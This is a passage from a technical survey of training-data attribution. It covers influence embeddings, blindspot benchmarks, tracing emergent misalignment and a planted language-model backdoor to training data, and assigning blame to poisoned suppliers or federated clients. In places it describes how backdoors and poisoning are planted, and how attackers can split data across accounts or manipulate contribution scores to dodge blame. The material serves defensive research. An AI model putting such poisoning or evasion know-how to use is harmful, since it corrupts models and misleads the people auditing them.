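2. **Compute a short vector for each example.** The influence embedding is $\mu(z)=\Lambda^{-1/2}M^{\top}g_z$, which has 100 entries in most of the experiments. The influence of $z$ on $q$ is then the dot product $\mu(z)\cdot\mu(q)$, where a positive value means that $z$ lowered the query's loss.
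3. **Cluster the test examples.** K-means divides them into slices according to their embeddings.
4. **Trace each slice.** The method adds up the embeddings in a slice and takes the dot product of this sum with each training example's embedding. The training examples with the most negative results are the slice's opponents, which did the most to raise its loss.

Wang and colleagues prove that

$$\lVert E(q)-E(q')\rVert^2\le C\,\lVert\mu(q)-\mu(q')\rVert^2,\qquad C=\sum_{i=1}^n\lVert\mu(z_i)\rVert^2 .$$

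Two test examples with similar embeddings must therefore have similar explanations. The converse doesn't follow from the inequality, so the method can still put errors with similar explanations in different groups.

The engineer has to choose the number of slices. In a variant, the engineer instead sets a minimum size and a maximum accuracy for each slice, such as at least 25 examples and at most 40% correct. The algorithm then keeps splitting the data until it finds slices that meet both conditions or until the pieces become too small.

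If the method uses only the network's last layer, a simple formula shows which errors tend to end up together. The similarity of two errors is the dot product of their gradients,

$$\big[(y-p)\cdot(y'-p')\big]\,\big[h\cdot h'\big],$$

where $y$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, $p$ lists the predicted probabilities, and $h$ lists the features that reach the last layer. For two confident misreadings of stop signs as speed limit signs, the first bracket is about 2. For one of these errors and a yield sign read as "no entry", it is 0. Errors that confuse the same two classes therefore tend to share a slice, and only the features can separate them.

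### Tests with planted faults

The benchmark dcbench contains 1,235 models trained on data with a known fault. Some were trained on too few examples of one kind, some on data in which a misleading feature accompanied a label, and some on data with wrong labels. Wang and colleagues compared InfEmbed with Domino, an earlier method that groups images using features from a separate model. The table shows how many of the top ten examples in a discovered slice belonged to the true slice.

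| Data | Method | Too few examples | Misleading feature | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images | Domino | 40% | 45% | 60% |
| | InfEmbed | 65% | 55% | 67% |
| Medical images | Domino | 39% | 60% | 58% |
| | InfEmbed | 57% | 62% | 73% |
| Medical time series | Domino | 60% | 55% | 90% |
| | InfEmbed | 64% | 65% | 81% |

InfEmbed did better in eight of the nine comparisons. But Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* that benchmarks of this kind plant only one weakness in each model, which can make the methods look better than they are.

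Plumb and colleagues' own benchmark, SpotCheck, plants up to three weaknesses, or blindspots, in a network that learns to recognise whether an artificial image contains a square. For each blindspot, they choose a combination of features, such as an orange circle and a grey background, and mislabel every training image that has it. The trained networks misclassified nearly all the images in these blindspots and classified 99% of the other images correctly.

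A discovery method reports up to ten groups of images. A group counts as correct if at least 80% of its images belong to one blindspot, and a blindspot counts as found if the correct groups cover at least 80% of it. Plumb and colleagues also planted blindspots in models trained on real photographs from the COCO dataset, and lowered both thresholds to 50% for those models.

| Method | Blindspots found, artificial images | False groups, artificial images | Blindspots found, photographs |
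|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

As the number of blindspots rose from one to three, every method found a smaller share of them on the artificial images, and the share generally shrank on the photographs too. Many of the methods' failures on the artificial images came from merging two or more blindspots into one group. The methods examined only images that contained a square, so every error was the same confusion, and only the images' other features could separate one blindspot from another. Supplier A's wrong labels and supplier B's stickers would be similarly hard to separate.

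Wang and colleagues ran InfEmbed on a version of SpotCheck with fewer features. It found 91% of the blindspots, compared with 85% for PlaneSpot, but 15% of its groups were false, compared with 7% of PlaneSpot's. The six-point gain is smaller than the uncertainty they report for InfEmbed's result. They don't break the results down by the number of blindspots, so it isn't clear whether InfEmbed merges fewer of them. They measured only how well the method grouped the errors, not whether the opponents of each group were the mislabelled training images.

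### What the clusters contained

Wang and colleagues tested the whole path from errors to training data on bone X-rays. In each of three versions, they added one kind of mark (a tag, a stripe or a blur) to every training X-ray from the mid-puberty age group and left the test images unaltered. The networks learned to rely on the mark and made errors on test X-rays from that age group, which lacked it. In all three versions, the slice with the lowest accuracy consisted mainly of those X-rays, and about 80% of its 50 strongest opponents were marked training images. Because each network had only one kind of mark, the experiment doesn't show that the method can separate two.

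They also examined models with no planted faults. An ImageNet classifier with about 69% accuracy had 25 weak slices containing 954 images. In one, the model often mistook sidewinders for horned vipers, and the strongest opponents were pictures of horned vipers. Another slice mixed vine snakes with analogue clocks. The opponents came from several classes, but all showed a clock hand, which looks a little like a thin snake. Grouping errors by subject would probably have separated the snakes from the clocks.

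These two slices are weaker evidence about causes than the X-rays. For simplicity, Wang and colleagues searched for the ImageNet opponents among the test images, which cannot have caused any of the errors. They argue this is acceptable because ImageNet's training and test images are similar. Nobody removed any training images and retrained the model to check the explanation.

The method also found groups of errors in a classifier of news articles. Nine slices accounted for 438 of its 475 errors. One slice contained 45 business articles that the model had classified as world news. Many of them mentioned a country. Another contained 139 articles, most of them labelled as science or technology, which the model usually classified as business. They included reports on Intel's profits and Google's competition with Microsoft, so the model's answers may have been reasonable and the test labels wrong.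 A company should check the test labels before it searches the training data for a fault.

InfEmbed can only group errors that appear in the test set. If the company's test set has no photographs of stickered stop signs, no slice will lead to the stickered training pictures.

### Tracing a direction inside the model

*Concept Influence*, a paper from the research organisation FAR.AI, traces a language model's behaviour to training data using a direction in the model's internal activity that represents the behaviour, instead of a particular response. When someone investigates malicious behaviour by starting from one malicious response, influence functions may find training examples that share its words or topic.

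When a language model processes a text $x$, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, $a(x)$. Researchers can find a direction $v$ along which these activations differ between, for example, malicious and harmless responses. The strength of the concept is then $f_v(x)=v\cdot a(x)$, and the influence of a training example $z$ is

$$\mathcal I_v(z)=-\,\nabla_\theta f_v(x)^{\top}H^{-1}g_z .$$

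With this sign, a positive value means that more weight on $z$ would strengthen the concept. The formula still needs a text $x$, so the researchers averaged the gradients of the responses that showed the behaviour most strongly. The method therefore changes the measure but still pools queries. The researchers found little difference between using one response and five.

They tested the method on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on harmful examples from one narrow area makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. They fine-tuned the language model Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets: insecure code, bad medical advice, extreme opinions and faulty mathematics. Half of each dataset was harmless. Another language model scored how "evil" the fine-tuned model's responses were, from 0 to 100.

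Training on all the insecure-code data gave an evil score of about 1%, while FAR.AI's summary of *Concept Influence* reports about 10% after training only on a subset selected by influence. Across the four datasets, the top 10% to 20% of examples could make a model more evil than the full dataset did. Part of this increase may come from leaving out the harmless half of the data, so the increase doesn't show that a few examples caused all the misbehaviour. Removing the highest-ranked examples lowered the evil score in every setting, and Concept Influence did this better than ordinary influence functions.

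The method takes as long as an influence function, so the paper also derives faster approximations. Replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix and dropping the terms that link activations to parameters leaves only a measure of how well $v$ matches the activation changes that the training example calls for. Projection Difference estimates this match by comparing the activations for the training response $y$ with those for the response $y'$ that the model would have given on its own. Vector Filter uses only the activations for $y$.

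| Method | Score of a training example | Time for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | $-g_q^{\top}H^{-1}g_z$ | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | $-\nabla_\theta f_v(x)^{\top}H^{-1}g_z$ | 1,170 seconds |
| Projection Difference | $v\cdot[a(x_z,y)-a(x_z,y')]$ | 142 seconds |
| Vector Filter | $v\cdot a(x_z,y)$ | 57 seconds |

The times for the first two methods don't include approximating the inverse Hessian. The approximations did well when the training data resembled the misbehaviour, as with bad medical advice and extreme opinions. They were less reliable for the faulty mathematics, which doesn't resemble malicious behaviour, and Vector Filter sometimes failed to find the harmful examples at all.

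### Could separate concepts separate causes?

If two faults act through different directions inside a model, an engineer could trace each direction to its own list of training examples. *Concept Influence* doesn't test this. The researchers fine-tuned a separate model on each dataset, so no model had learned from both insecure code and bad medical advice.

Even with such a model, tracing "evil" would probably return both kinds of data, because the concept describes the failure and not its cause. A second concept would help only if the two directions were fairly distinct. Suppose both have length 1 and their cosine similarity is 0.6. Under Vector Filter, a training example that scores 10 on the first concept gets 6 on the second from the overlap alone. It would outrank an example that scores 5 on the second concept but is unrelated to the first. An engineer could subtract the overlap, but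 the two faults might also affect the shared part.

In a smaller experiment in the paper, the researchers looked for directions that represent a fault. They planted a backdoor in a small language model and compared its internal features with those of the model before the change. Without using their knowledge of the trigger, they selected features that had appeared only after the backdoor training and traced them to training data. One set of these features ranked most of the backdoor examples above the clean ones, with an area under the precision-recall curve of about 0.95. The model had only one backdoor. With two, the new features might divide into two sets that an engineer could trace separately.

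Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) compares failures with training data in OLMo 2 7B, a model that nobody had deliberately corrupted. After preference training, in which each example pairs an accepted response with a rejected one, the model complied with some harmful requests it had previously refused, particularly when the request included a formatting instruction such as a word limit.

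Goodfire, an interpretability company, represented each test prompt by the difference in activations between the model's new and old responses, and each training example by the difference between its accepted and rejected responses. It then computed the similarity of every prompt to every training example and clustered both. Some clusters captured changes in formatting or longer greetings. Two contained harmful requests that the model had started to answer. The training examples in one of these rewarded compliance, while those in the other rewarded refusal, the opposite of what the model learned. Separating the two groups can help an engineer avoid deleting examples that counteract the failure.

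The clusters of harmful requests included prompts both with and without a formatting instruction. Goodfire does not claim that clustering alone would have shown that the instruction mattered.

### Two faults behind the same failure

Grouping failures works best when each failure has one cause. *Improving Test Distance for Failure Clustering with Hypergraph Modelling* (2021), which clusters failed software tests, explicitly assumes one cause per failure and leaves overlapping groups to future work. InfEmbed makes the same assumption in practice, because it clusters with K-means, which puts each error into exactly one slice.

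Suppose some of the company's misread stop signs have stickers and others don't. The wrong labels may explain the errors on plain signs, and the backdoor the errors on stickered ones. Sorting the photographs by sticker could then separate the two faults, even though the model gave the same wrong answer to both groups. But both faults may contribute to the error on a single stickered sign. The influence scores for that photograph are then high for both the mislabeled and the stickered training pictures, and sorting photographs can't separate them. In the double-trigger test by Shan and colleagues, the failure likewise had two causes, and their tool returned the poison from both attacks as one set.

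The engineer can next cluster the training examples behind the query, as Choi and colleagues do, or alter the query itself. If the engineer covers the sticker in the photograph and the model still answers "speed limit", the backdoor was not necessary for the error, and a trace of the altered photograph should lead to the wrong labels. If adding the sticker to a stop sign that the model normally reads correctly produces the same answer, the backdoor can cause the error with little help from other causes. When both results occur, the failure is redundant. This procedure follows from the definition of redundancy, but it requires the engineer to notice the sticker, and neither Wang and colleagues nor *Concept Influence* tried it.

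### One fault behind unlike failures

The opposite mistake is to treat several effects of one fault as separate problems. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. They asked the model 44 questions about everyday relationships, its own character and views, and safety. It gave harmful answers in about 45% of cases, although most of the questions had nothing to do with careers.

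These answers fall into three groups by topic, but a ranking of the training data based on one group of questions also worked reasonably well for the other two. Similar rankings are a sign that different failures share a cause, so it makes sense to compare the rankings before looking for a separate fault in each group.

The harmful examples in this dataset were also highly redundant. A random 5% of them produced slightly more misalignment than the full dataset. Removing a random 20% made almost no difference, and removing the most influential 20% lowered the rate of harmful answers only from 45% to about 40%. Sorting the failures correctly would not by itself have led to a small set of examples whose removal repaired the model.

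Comparing rankings can fail if one fault affects different training examples in different ways. Suppose a software error at supplier A moved every label in a spreadsheet down by one row, so that some stop signs were labeled "speed limit" and some yield signs "no entry". Tracing the misread stop signs would lead to one set of training pictures, and tracing the misread yield signs would lead to another, with little overlap. InfEmbed would probably put the two kinds of error in different slices, which is correct under its definition of coherence because different training examples influenced them. Only the delivery records would show that both sets of pictures came from the same spreadsheet.

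## Dividing responsibility among data sources and training stages

A company that has found several hundred suspect pictures can delete them, but if a supplier's annotators misunderstood a sign, the next delivery will contain the same mistakes. It is often more useful to identify which supplier, labeller, client or training stage to correct.

Responsibility for a failure can be easier to assign to a whole data source than to a single example. The effect of removing one example is often too small to distinguish from random variation between training runs, while removing everything from one supplier is more likely to have a detectable effect.

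### Scoring a whole source at once

Ley, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Group Data Attribution*, divide the $n$ training examples into $k$ groups and give each group one score. The score can refer to any measurable property $\phi$ of the model, such as its loss on one photograph or its average loss on all stop signs at night. For influence functions, the estimated effect of removing group $S$ is

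$$\frac1n\,\nabla\phi(\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\Big[\sum_{z\in S}L(z,\hat\theta)\Big].$$

This is the same additive estimate with less computation. The software adds up the losses in each group and takes one gradient of the total, instead of adding up a separate gradient for every example. With 100,000 pictures from 20 suppliers, it takes 20 gradients instead of 100,000, although each one covers many pictures. Ley and colleagues applied the same idea to TracIn and TRAK and report speed-ups of 10 to 50 times on tables, images and text, with some reduction in accuracy.

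The faster calculation has the same errors as the sum it replaces, so it can badly underestimate a supplier's responsibility when its faulty pictures are near-copies. It can also hide a few faulty pictures in a large delivery. Suppose supplier B sent 10,000 good pictures that each push the model away from the wrong answer by 0.01, and 40 stickered pictures that each push it towards the wrong answer by 2. The supplier's total is 80 − 100 = −20, so it appears to have helped.

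### Tracing a label to the rule that voted for it

Some companies label their data with programs instead of people. In programmatic weak supervision, each labelling function, such as a keyword rule or an older model, votes on the examples it recognises, and a label model combines the votes into a probability for each class. Koh and colleagues estimated a function's influence by adding up the scores of the examples it had labelled, but this sum can't separate the influence of two functions that voted on the same examples.

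*Understanding Programmatic Weak Supervision via Source-aware Influence Function* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) splits the training loss further. If $W_{ijc}$ is the weight that rule $j$'s vote gives to class $c$ for example $i$, and $p_c(x_i)$ is the model's probability for that class, the loss on the example is a sum of terms

$$\ell_{ijc}=-\frac{W_{ijc}}{\sum_{j'}\sum_{c'}W_{ij'c'}}\,\ln p_c(x_i).$$

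Each term's influence on the query is $-g_q^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla_\theta\ell_{ijc}$. Summing these influences over all examples and classes gives a rule's score, and summing over all rules and classes gives an example's usual score.

If two rules vote to label a photograph of a stop sign "speed limit" and a third votes for "stop", all with equal weight, the training label is two-thirds "speed limit" and one-third "stop". An ordinary influence function gives the photograph one score, in which the correct vote partly offsets the two wrong ones, while a finer version of the function scores each vote separately.

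The two ways of removing a vote treat redundancy differently. Reweighting deletes the vote's term and leaves the others unchanged. Weight-moving also rescales the remaining votes so that the probabilities still sum to one. Only the reweighting scores can be added up. If all three rules wrongly vote "speed limit", it follows from the formulas that reweighting gives each vote a third of the photograph's influence, while weight-moving gives each vote zero because the other two still produce the same label. The same redundancy arises with the two suppliers who each deliver enough poison.

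Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 13 datasets. It was 9% to 37% better than the alternatives at finding individual rules' wrong votes. Discarding harmful terms also improved test loss by 13% to 24% more than ordinary influence functions did. Labelling rules make different mistakes on the same data, so these tests are closer than most to the case of a model with several faulty sources. But it is easier to check whether a vote is wrong than whether a rule caused a particular failure.

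### Shapley shares depend on who counts as a source

When two suppliers each deliver 80 poisoned examples and 50 are enough to create a backdoor, leave-one-out retraining assigns no responsibility to either, because the backdoor still appears when one supplier's data is removed. The Shapley value does better here. It averages a source's added effect over every order in which the sources could join. If the payoff is 1 when the backdoor appears and 0 when it doesn't, the supplier that joins first adds 1 and the other adds 0. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each gets half of the responsibility.

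If the second supplier instead delivers its 80 examples through two accounts of 40, there are three sources and six possible orders. The first supplier produces the backdoor if it comes first, and also if it comes second, because the one account ahead of it has only 40 examples. That covers four of the six orders, so its share rises to two-thirds. Each account gets a sixth, so the second supplier's total falls to a third, although the training data are the same.

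| How the second supplier delivers its 80 examples | First supplier's share | Second supplier's total |
|---|---|---|
| One account of 80 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Accounts of 50 and 30 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Two accounts of 40 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Four accounts of 20 | 3/5 | 2/5 |
| Eight accounts of 10 | 5/9 | 4/9 |

Splitting its delivery across accounts reduces the second supplier's blame only when no single account reaches the threshold, and in this table two equal accounts reduce it most. If the first supplier also splits its delivery into two accounts of 40, each supplier's total share of the blame returns to half.

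The shares also don't depend on quantity above the threshold. A supplier with 500 poisoned examples and one with 50 would each get half the blame, because either could have caused the failure alone. That may be reasonable for deciding whose contract to end, but less so for setting damages.

When influence scores are added up, a supplier's total is the same however it divides its data among accounts, but the sum is inaccurate when examples are redundant. Shapley shares can depend on how the data is divided, so a company that wants to use them should decide what counts as one source before computing them, and treat accounts controlled by the same party as one source if it can identify them.

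### Tracing data owners who keep their data private

Hospitals or banks sometimes want to train a model together without showing one another their records. They can do this with secure multi-party computation, in which several servers train the model on encrypted shares of the data. When a model trained this way misclassifies an input, UTrace, a tool by Rose and colleagues, ranks the data owners without revealing scores for their individual examples.

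To keep a large clean dataset from hiding a little poison, UTrace looks only at each owner's most suspicious examples. If $T_k(D_i)$ contains the $k$ examples from owner $i$ with the highest GAS scores (the renormalised version of TracIn), the owner's score is

$$s_i=\frac1k\sum_{z\in T_k(D_i)}\mathrm{GAS}(z,q).$$

On CIFAR-10, $k = 32$ worked well. For a fixed set of model checkpoints, an example's GAS score doesn't depend on how many copies of it other owners hold, so redundancy can't mask poisoned examples the way it does in leave-one-out retraining.

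Rose and colleagues divided the training data among ten owners and put the poisoned examples in one to four of the owners' datasets. They compared UTrace with an unlearning method like the one in *Poison Forensics*, applied to one owner's data at a time. The table shows the share of malicious owners that each method identified, with thresholds chosen so that each method would accuse about 0.1% of innocent owners on a clean model.

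| Attack on CIFAR-10 | UTrace, one malicious owner | UTrace, four | Unlearning, one | Unlearning, four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.8% | 95.5% | 100% | 100% |
| BadNets with noisy labels | 99.5% | 95.3% | 22.1% | 0% |
| Subpopulation (wrong labels in one part of the data) | 72.2% | 24.0% | 92.1% | 1.6% |
| Witches' Brew | 50.0% | 0% | 25.0% | 0% |
| Sleeper Agent | 35.3% | 0.2% | 79.4% | 9.4% |

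Spreading the poisoned examples over more owners made nearly every attack harder to trace. One likely reason is that an owner with fewer than $k$ poisoned examples has some clean ones in its top $k$, which lowers the owner's average. Unlearning did better than UTrace on Sleeper Agent, a backdoor attack whose poisoned images are correctly labeled and only slightly altered.

UTrace's rankings were more reliable than its accusations. When four malicious owners used the Witches' Brew attack, UTrace flagged nobody, yet its top-ranked owner was always malicious. An investigator who checked that owner would have found one culprit but would not have known how many more owners to check.

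### Tracing clients in federated learning

In federated learning, a server sends the current model to many clients, each client trains it further on its own data, and the server combines the clients' updates into the next version. The server never sees the training data. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduces FLForensics, which traces a misclassified input $q$ to clients by using stored copies of the model and of the updates. The first score of client $i$ is

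$$s_i=-\sum_{t}\eta_t\,\nabla L(q,\theta_t)\cdot u_t^{(i)},$$

where $u_t^{(i)}$ is the client's update in round $t$ and the loss refers to the model's wrong answer. This is close to TracIn, with clients in place of training examples. A high score means that the client's updates pushed the model towards the error.

An innocent client can also get a high score. Suppose the clients are fleets of delivery vans and one fleet drives mostly on motorways, where nearly every sign is a speed limit. Its updates make the model more likely to answer "speed limit" to anything, including a stop sign with a sticker. FLForensics therefore computes a second score, $s_i'$, in the same way for an unrelated input, such as random noise, with the same label. The motorway fleet should score high on both, while a client that planted the sticker should score high only on the first.

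The tool clusters the clients by their two scores and keeps the clusters whose average $s_i$ is positive. It then divides the sum of $s_i'$ by the sum of $s_i$ for each kept cluster and for all kept clusters combined. It labels a cluster malicious if that cluster's ratio is no higher than the combined ratio.

Jia and colleagues ran three attacks on each of five datasets, mostly with 100 clients, of which 20% were malicious. FLForensics classified at least 95% of clients correctly in all 15 tests. It accused at most 3.8% of the innocent clients and missed at most 12.5% of the malicious ones. With only the first of its two scores, it accused at least 10% of the innocent clients in 13 of the tests. When 40% of the clients were malicious on CIFAR-10, it missed 5% of the malicious clients and accused no innocent ones.

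They also adapted two methods that trace single examples, and even gave both methods access to the clients' data. The tool from *Poison Forensics* classified between 60% and 100% of clients correctly, and a method based on GAS classified between 48% and 99% correctly.

Weak attacks are harder to trace. When each malicious client attacked in a randomly chosen fifth of the rounds, the attack succeeded 20% of the time and the tool missed 35% of the malicious clients. With one trigger that never worked, the tool missed every malicious client and accused 12.5% of the innocent ones. Missing those malicious clients is a smaller flaw than it seems, because a client whose attack failed didn't cause the error. But the false accusations show why someone should check that the input was the target of an attack before accusing any client.

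Finding most of the sources responsible for a failure can be enough to repair the model. In one CIFAR-10 test, FLForensics missed 10% of the malicious clients, but retraining without the clients it flagged still cut the attack's success rate from 17.4% to 5.6% and slightly raised accuracy.

### Two independent attackers

Both sets of experiments used several malicious participants, but those participants all carried out the same attack. The experiments therefore show that a method can find one attacker who controls many accounts, but not what happens when two attackers independently poison the same model.

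The decision rule in FLForensics seems to clear some attackers when the group contains no innocent clients. The overall ratio is a weighted average of the clusters' ratios, so unless all the ratios are equal, at least one cluster is above it and the tool clears that cluster. This works well when the group includes innocent clients like the motorway fleet. Suppose two attackers' clients form separate clusters with ratios of 0.1 and 0.3, the innocent fleet has a ratio of 1.1, and the three clusters have equal totals of $s_i$. The overall ratio is 0.5, and the tool correctly flags both attackers. Without the innocent cluster, the overall ratio is 0.2, and the tool clears the second attacker. This example is a calculation from the published rule, and nobody has reported the case.

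If the attackers use different triggers and the customer's photograph contains only the first attacker's, the second attacker's clients should mostly look innocent, because they did little to cause that error. Finding them would require another photograph that contains the second attacker's trigger.

Participants may also try to influence the scores. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) shows that one participant in a distributed training run can substantially raise its own contribution score while the model's accuracy stays about the same. Some other participants' shares rose and others fell, although those participants had done nothing differently. A standard defence that filters out unusual updates almost never detected the manipulation. The scores (Shapley and leave-one-out) measured how useful each participant was, and the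 experiments didn't test tracing a failure back to its causes. Still, a company that pays or excludes suppliers according to such scores gives them a reason to manipulate the results, and checking the model's accuracy won't reveal the manipulation.

### Stages of training as sources

Many models are trained in stages on different data. If the company trains a model first on supplier A's pictures and then on supplier B's, it may want to know which stage caused a failure. An ordinary influence function can't show this, because it treats the model as the single best fit to all the data and doesn't account for the order in which the data were used.

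A model with one parameter $\theta$ shows how large the error can be. The loss is $\frac12(\theta-z)^2$, the first stage has ten training numbers that average 0, and the second has ten that average 1. The best fit to all twenty is their average, 0.5. But if the first stage runs until $\theta=0$ and the second then takes 50 steps with a step size of 0.1, the model ends at 0.995. Raising one of the first-stage numbers by 1 would move the pooled average by 0.05, but it moves the actual model by only 0.0005, because each second-stage step shrinks the first stage's remaining effect by a tenth. The influence function computed on the pooled data therefore overstates the first stage's effect by a factor of about 100.

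Unrolling, the step-by-step approach that Hara and colleagues introduced in 2019, does account for the order, but it requires storing every intermediate version of the model, which is impractical for large networks. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each one. For an example $z$ from the first of two stages, the predicted effect of removal on the query's loss is

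$$\frac1{n_1}\,g_q^{\top}\;\underbrace{e^{-\eta_2K_2H_2}}_{\text{what survives stage 2}}\;\underbrace{\big(I-e^{-\eta_1K_1H_1}\big)H_1^{-1}\,g_z}_{\text{what the model learned in stage 1}} .$$

Here $n_1$ is the number of first-stage examples, and stage $\ell$ has $K_\ell$ steps of average size $\eta_\ell$ and an average Hessian $H_\ell$. The gradient $g_z$ is also an average over the first stage. If the first stage runs for a very long time and there is no second stage, the formula reduces to the ordinary influence function.

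In a direction with curvature $\sigma$, a fraction $e^{-\eta_2K_2\sigma}$ of the first stage's effect survives the second stage. After 100 steps of size 0.1, 0.005% survives in a direction with curvature 1, and 90% survives in a direction with curvature 0.01. If the first stage planted the sticker backdoor and the second stage's pictures contain no stickers, those pictures may provide very little curvature in the direction that matters for the sticker, so the backdoor could survive almost intact. The effect of ordinary wrong labels on stop signs would fade faster if the second stage contained many correctly labelled stop signs. These predictions about faults follow from the formula, but Bae and colleagues didn't test them.

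One experiment tested attribution across two training stages. Networks first learned digits rotated by four different angles, then digits at a fifth angle. The researchers predicted how first-stage examples affected the final model's answers on the fifth angle, and checked the predictions against networks retrained on random halves of the data. Their method predicted the effects better than influence functions, TracIn and two other methods did. The results were similar for pictures in several styles, such as photographs and sketches. The main version of their method takes about six times as much computation as an influence function because it uses six checkpoints.

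### Pretraining and fine-tuning in language models

Language models usually learn from a large general corpus first (pretraining) and then from smaller, more specific datasets (fine-tuning). *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) presents a method for tracing a fine-tuned model's behaviour to its pretraining data. An earlier extension of influence functions handled only models whose pretrained part stayed fixed while engineers trained a new classifier on top. The newer method works even when fine-tuning changes every parameter, which is now the common practice.

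An engineer may want to know whether to examine pretraining or fine-tuning before searching either dataset. *TuCo* (2025) measures how much fine-tuning contributed to a single response by comparing the fine-tuned model with the pretrained one. This treats fine-tuning as one source and doesn't identify individual examples, but it could keep the engineer from searching the wrong data.

Pretraining and fine-tuning may both contribute to a failure. According to a 2024 explanation described in *TuCo*, safety training can fail when a request resembles the pretraining data but nothing in the safety-training data, so the model answers it competently and unsafely. The failure then results from an ability learned in pretraining and a gap left by fine-tuning. This can happen even if neither dataset contains a wrong example, and a traceback that only ranks existing examples can't identify the missing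 ones.

Influence also changes during pretraining. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) measures how strongly different types of data move a model towards its final parameters. Literature had more influence early on, while science and mathematics texts became more influential later. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) also studies influence stage by stage. It compares its predictions with leave-one-out retraining in a toy model, then studies the public Pythia language models. These results are another reason not to rely on a single checkpoint. But data can move a model towards its final parameters without causing a particular failure, so the first paper's results don't tell an engineer which type of data to repair.

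### When one example changes which data arrive later

When a model helps choose its own training data, removing one example can change which examples it collects later. This happens in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from the results of its actions. The discussion so far has assumed that the other examples stay in place. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) distinguishes two questions. The replay question is how the final model would change if an earlier example had less weight and all the later data stayed the same. The intervention question is how the final model would change if the altered model collected new data.

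Suppose the company's model chooses which photographs to request next. After learning from one mislabelled stop sign, it is equally likely to request city photographs, which lead to a final accuracy of 90%, or motorway photographs, which lead to 60%. The expected accuracy is 75%. Without the mislabelled picture, accuracy would be two points higher with either batch. But the model would also be less uncertain about stop signs, so the chance that it requests city photographs would fall to 30%. Expected accuracy would then be 0.3 × 92% + 0.7 × 62% = 71%. Replay keeps the same batch, so it predicts that removing the picture would raise accuracy by two points, when expected accuracy would actually fall by four.

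Rege proves a general version of this split. For a small change in an example's weight,

$$\text{intervention effect}=\text{average replay effect}+\sum_c \dot Q(c)\,F(c),$$

where $c$ runs over the possible sequences of later data, $F(c)$ is the final result after sequence $c$, and $\dot Q(c)$ is the rate at which the change in weight alters that sequence's probability. With a fixed dataset the last term is zero. In the most extreme case Rege constructs, a learner makes only two choices, and the two effects have opposite signs.

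Replaying more logs doesn't solve the problem, because replays contain no information about how the data would change if the model were different. Rege proves that two environments can give identical results for every possible replay and still differ in the effect of an intervention.

The company can recover the answer by reweighting the recorded sequences to match what the altered model would have chosen, provided that the model affects later data only through its choices and the company knows the probability of each choice. This works only if the original model had some chance of making those choices. If the model's state also affects the data in some unknown way, the records are not enough. When learning steps are small and no choice is close to certain or impossible, replay is a good approximation, with an error proportional to the square of the step size.

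These are mathematical results, illustrated with very simple learners, so they don't show how large the error would be in a language model. They do make it harder to treat faults as separate. If the motorway photographs also had labelling errors, the early mislabelled picture would have affected how many of those errors entered the training data. The motorway supplier would still be responsible for its labels, but correcting that picture's label would change how much damage the supplier's errors did.

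## Testing a diagnosis that names several causes

Suppose a traceback produces the diagnosis that supplier A's wrong labels and supplier B's stickered pictures both make the model misread stickered stop signs. The company can test this by training a model on each of four versions of the data: everything, everything except A's faulty pictures, everything except B's, and everything except both. It then measures each model's failure rate on the same photographs. This is a factorial design, which covers every combination of the factors.

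### Reading the four results

The failure rates in this table are invented. Each row shows a different way for the two faults to combine.

| How the faults combine | Neither removed | A removed | B removed | Both removed | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 40% | 38% | 37% | 5% | 30 points |
| Each adds its own share | 40% | 20% | 25% | 5% | 0 points |
| Both are needed | 40% | 6% | 7% | 5% | −32 points |

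In the first row, removing A's pictures lowers the failure rate by 2 points and removing B's lowers it by 3. An engineer who tried one repair at a time would probably abandon both. Removing both lowers the rate by 35 points, which is 30 more than the two single effects combined. If $r$ is the failure rate and its subscript lists what the company removed, the interaction is

$$(r_0-r_{AB})-(r_0-r_A)-(r_0-r_B)=r_A+r_B-r_0-r_{AB}=38+37-40-5=30.$$

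Removing B's pictures gains 3 points while A's are still in the data and 33 points once A's are gone, which is the pattern of redundant causes. The 5% of errors that remain have some other cause, which the experiment doesn't identify.

In the third row, either repair alone nearly ends the failure, so an engineer who tested only one would think the diagnosis was complete. The same pattern appears if the two removal sets share the pictures that caused the failure, so the sets should not overlap.

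The size of an interaction also depends on the scale used to measure it. *CONCORD-Rec* (2026), which uses the same kind of formula to test parts of a recommendation system, defines each interaction relative to a chosen metric. If either of two repairs alone cuts a failure rate from 40% to 20%, and both together cut it to 10%, the interaction is −10 points when the company subtracts rates and zero when it compares ratios. The choice of scale makes little difference in the first row of the table. If the two repairs there acted independently, the joint rate would be about 35% on either scale, far above the observed 5%.

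The four datasets also differ in size. As Li, Le and colleagues (2026) point out in *LoRIF*, deleting data while keeping the number of passes fixed also reduces the number of training steps. The company can check for this effect by removing equally large random sets of fault-free pictures, or avoid it by correcting the faulty labels instead of deleting the pictures.

### More than two faults

With $d$ suspected faults there are $2^d$ combinations, so three faults give 8 and ten give 1,024. Each combination needs several training runs because results vary from run to run. *CONCORD-Rec* trains all eight combinations of three components, then adds a fourth component only to the most informative ones.

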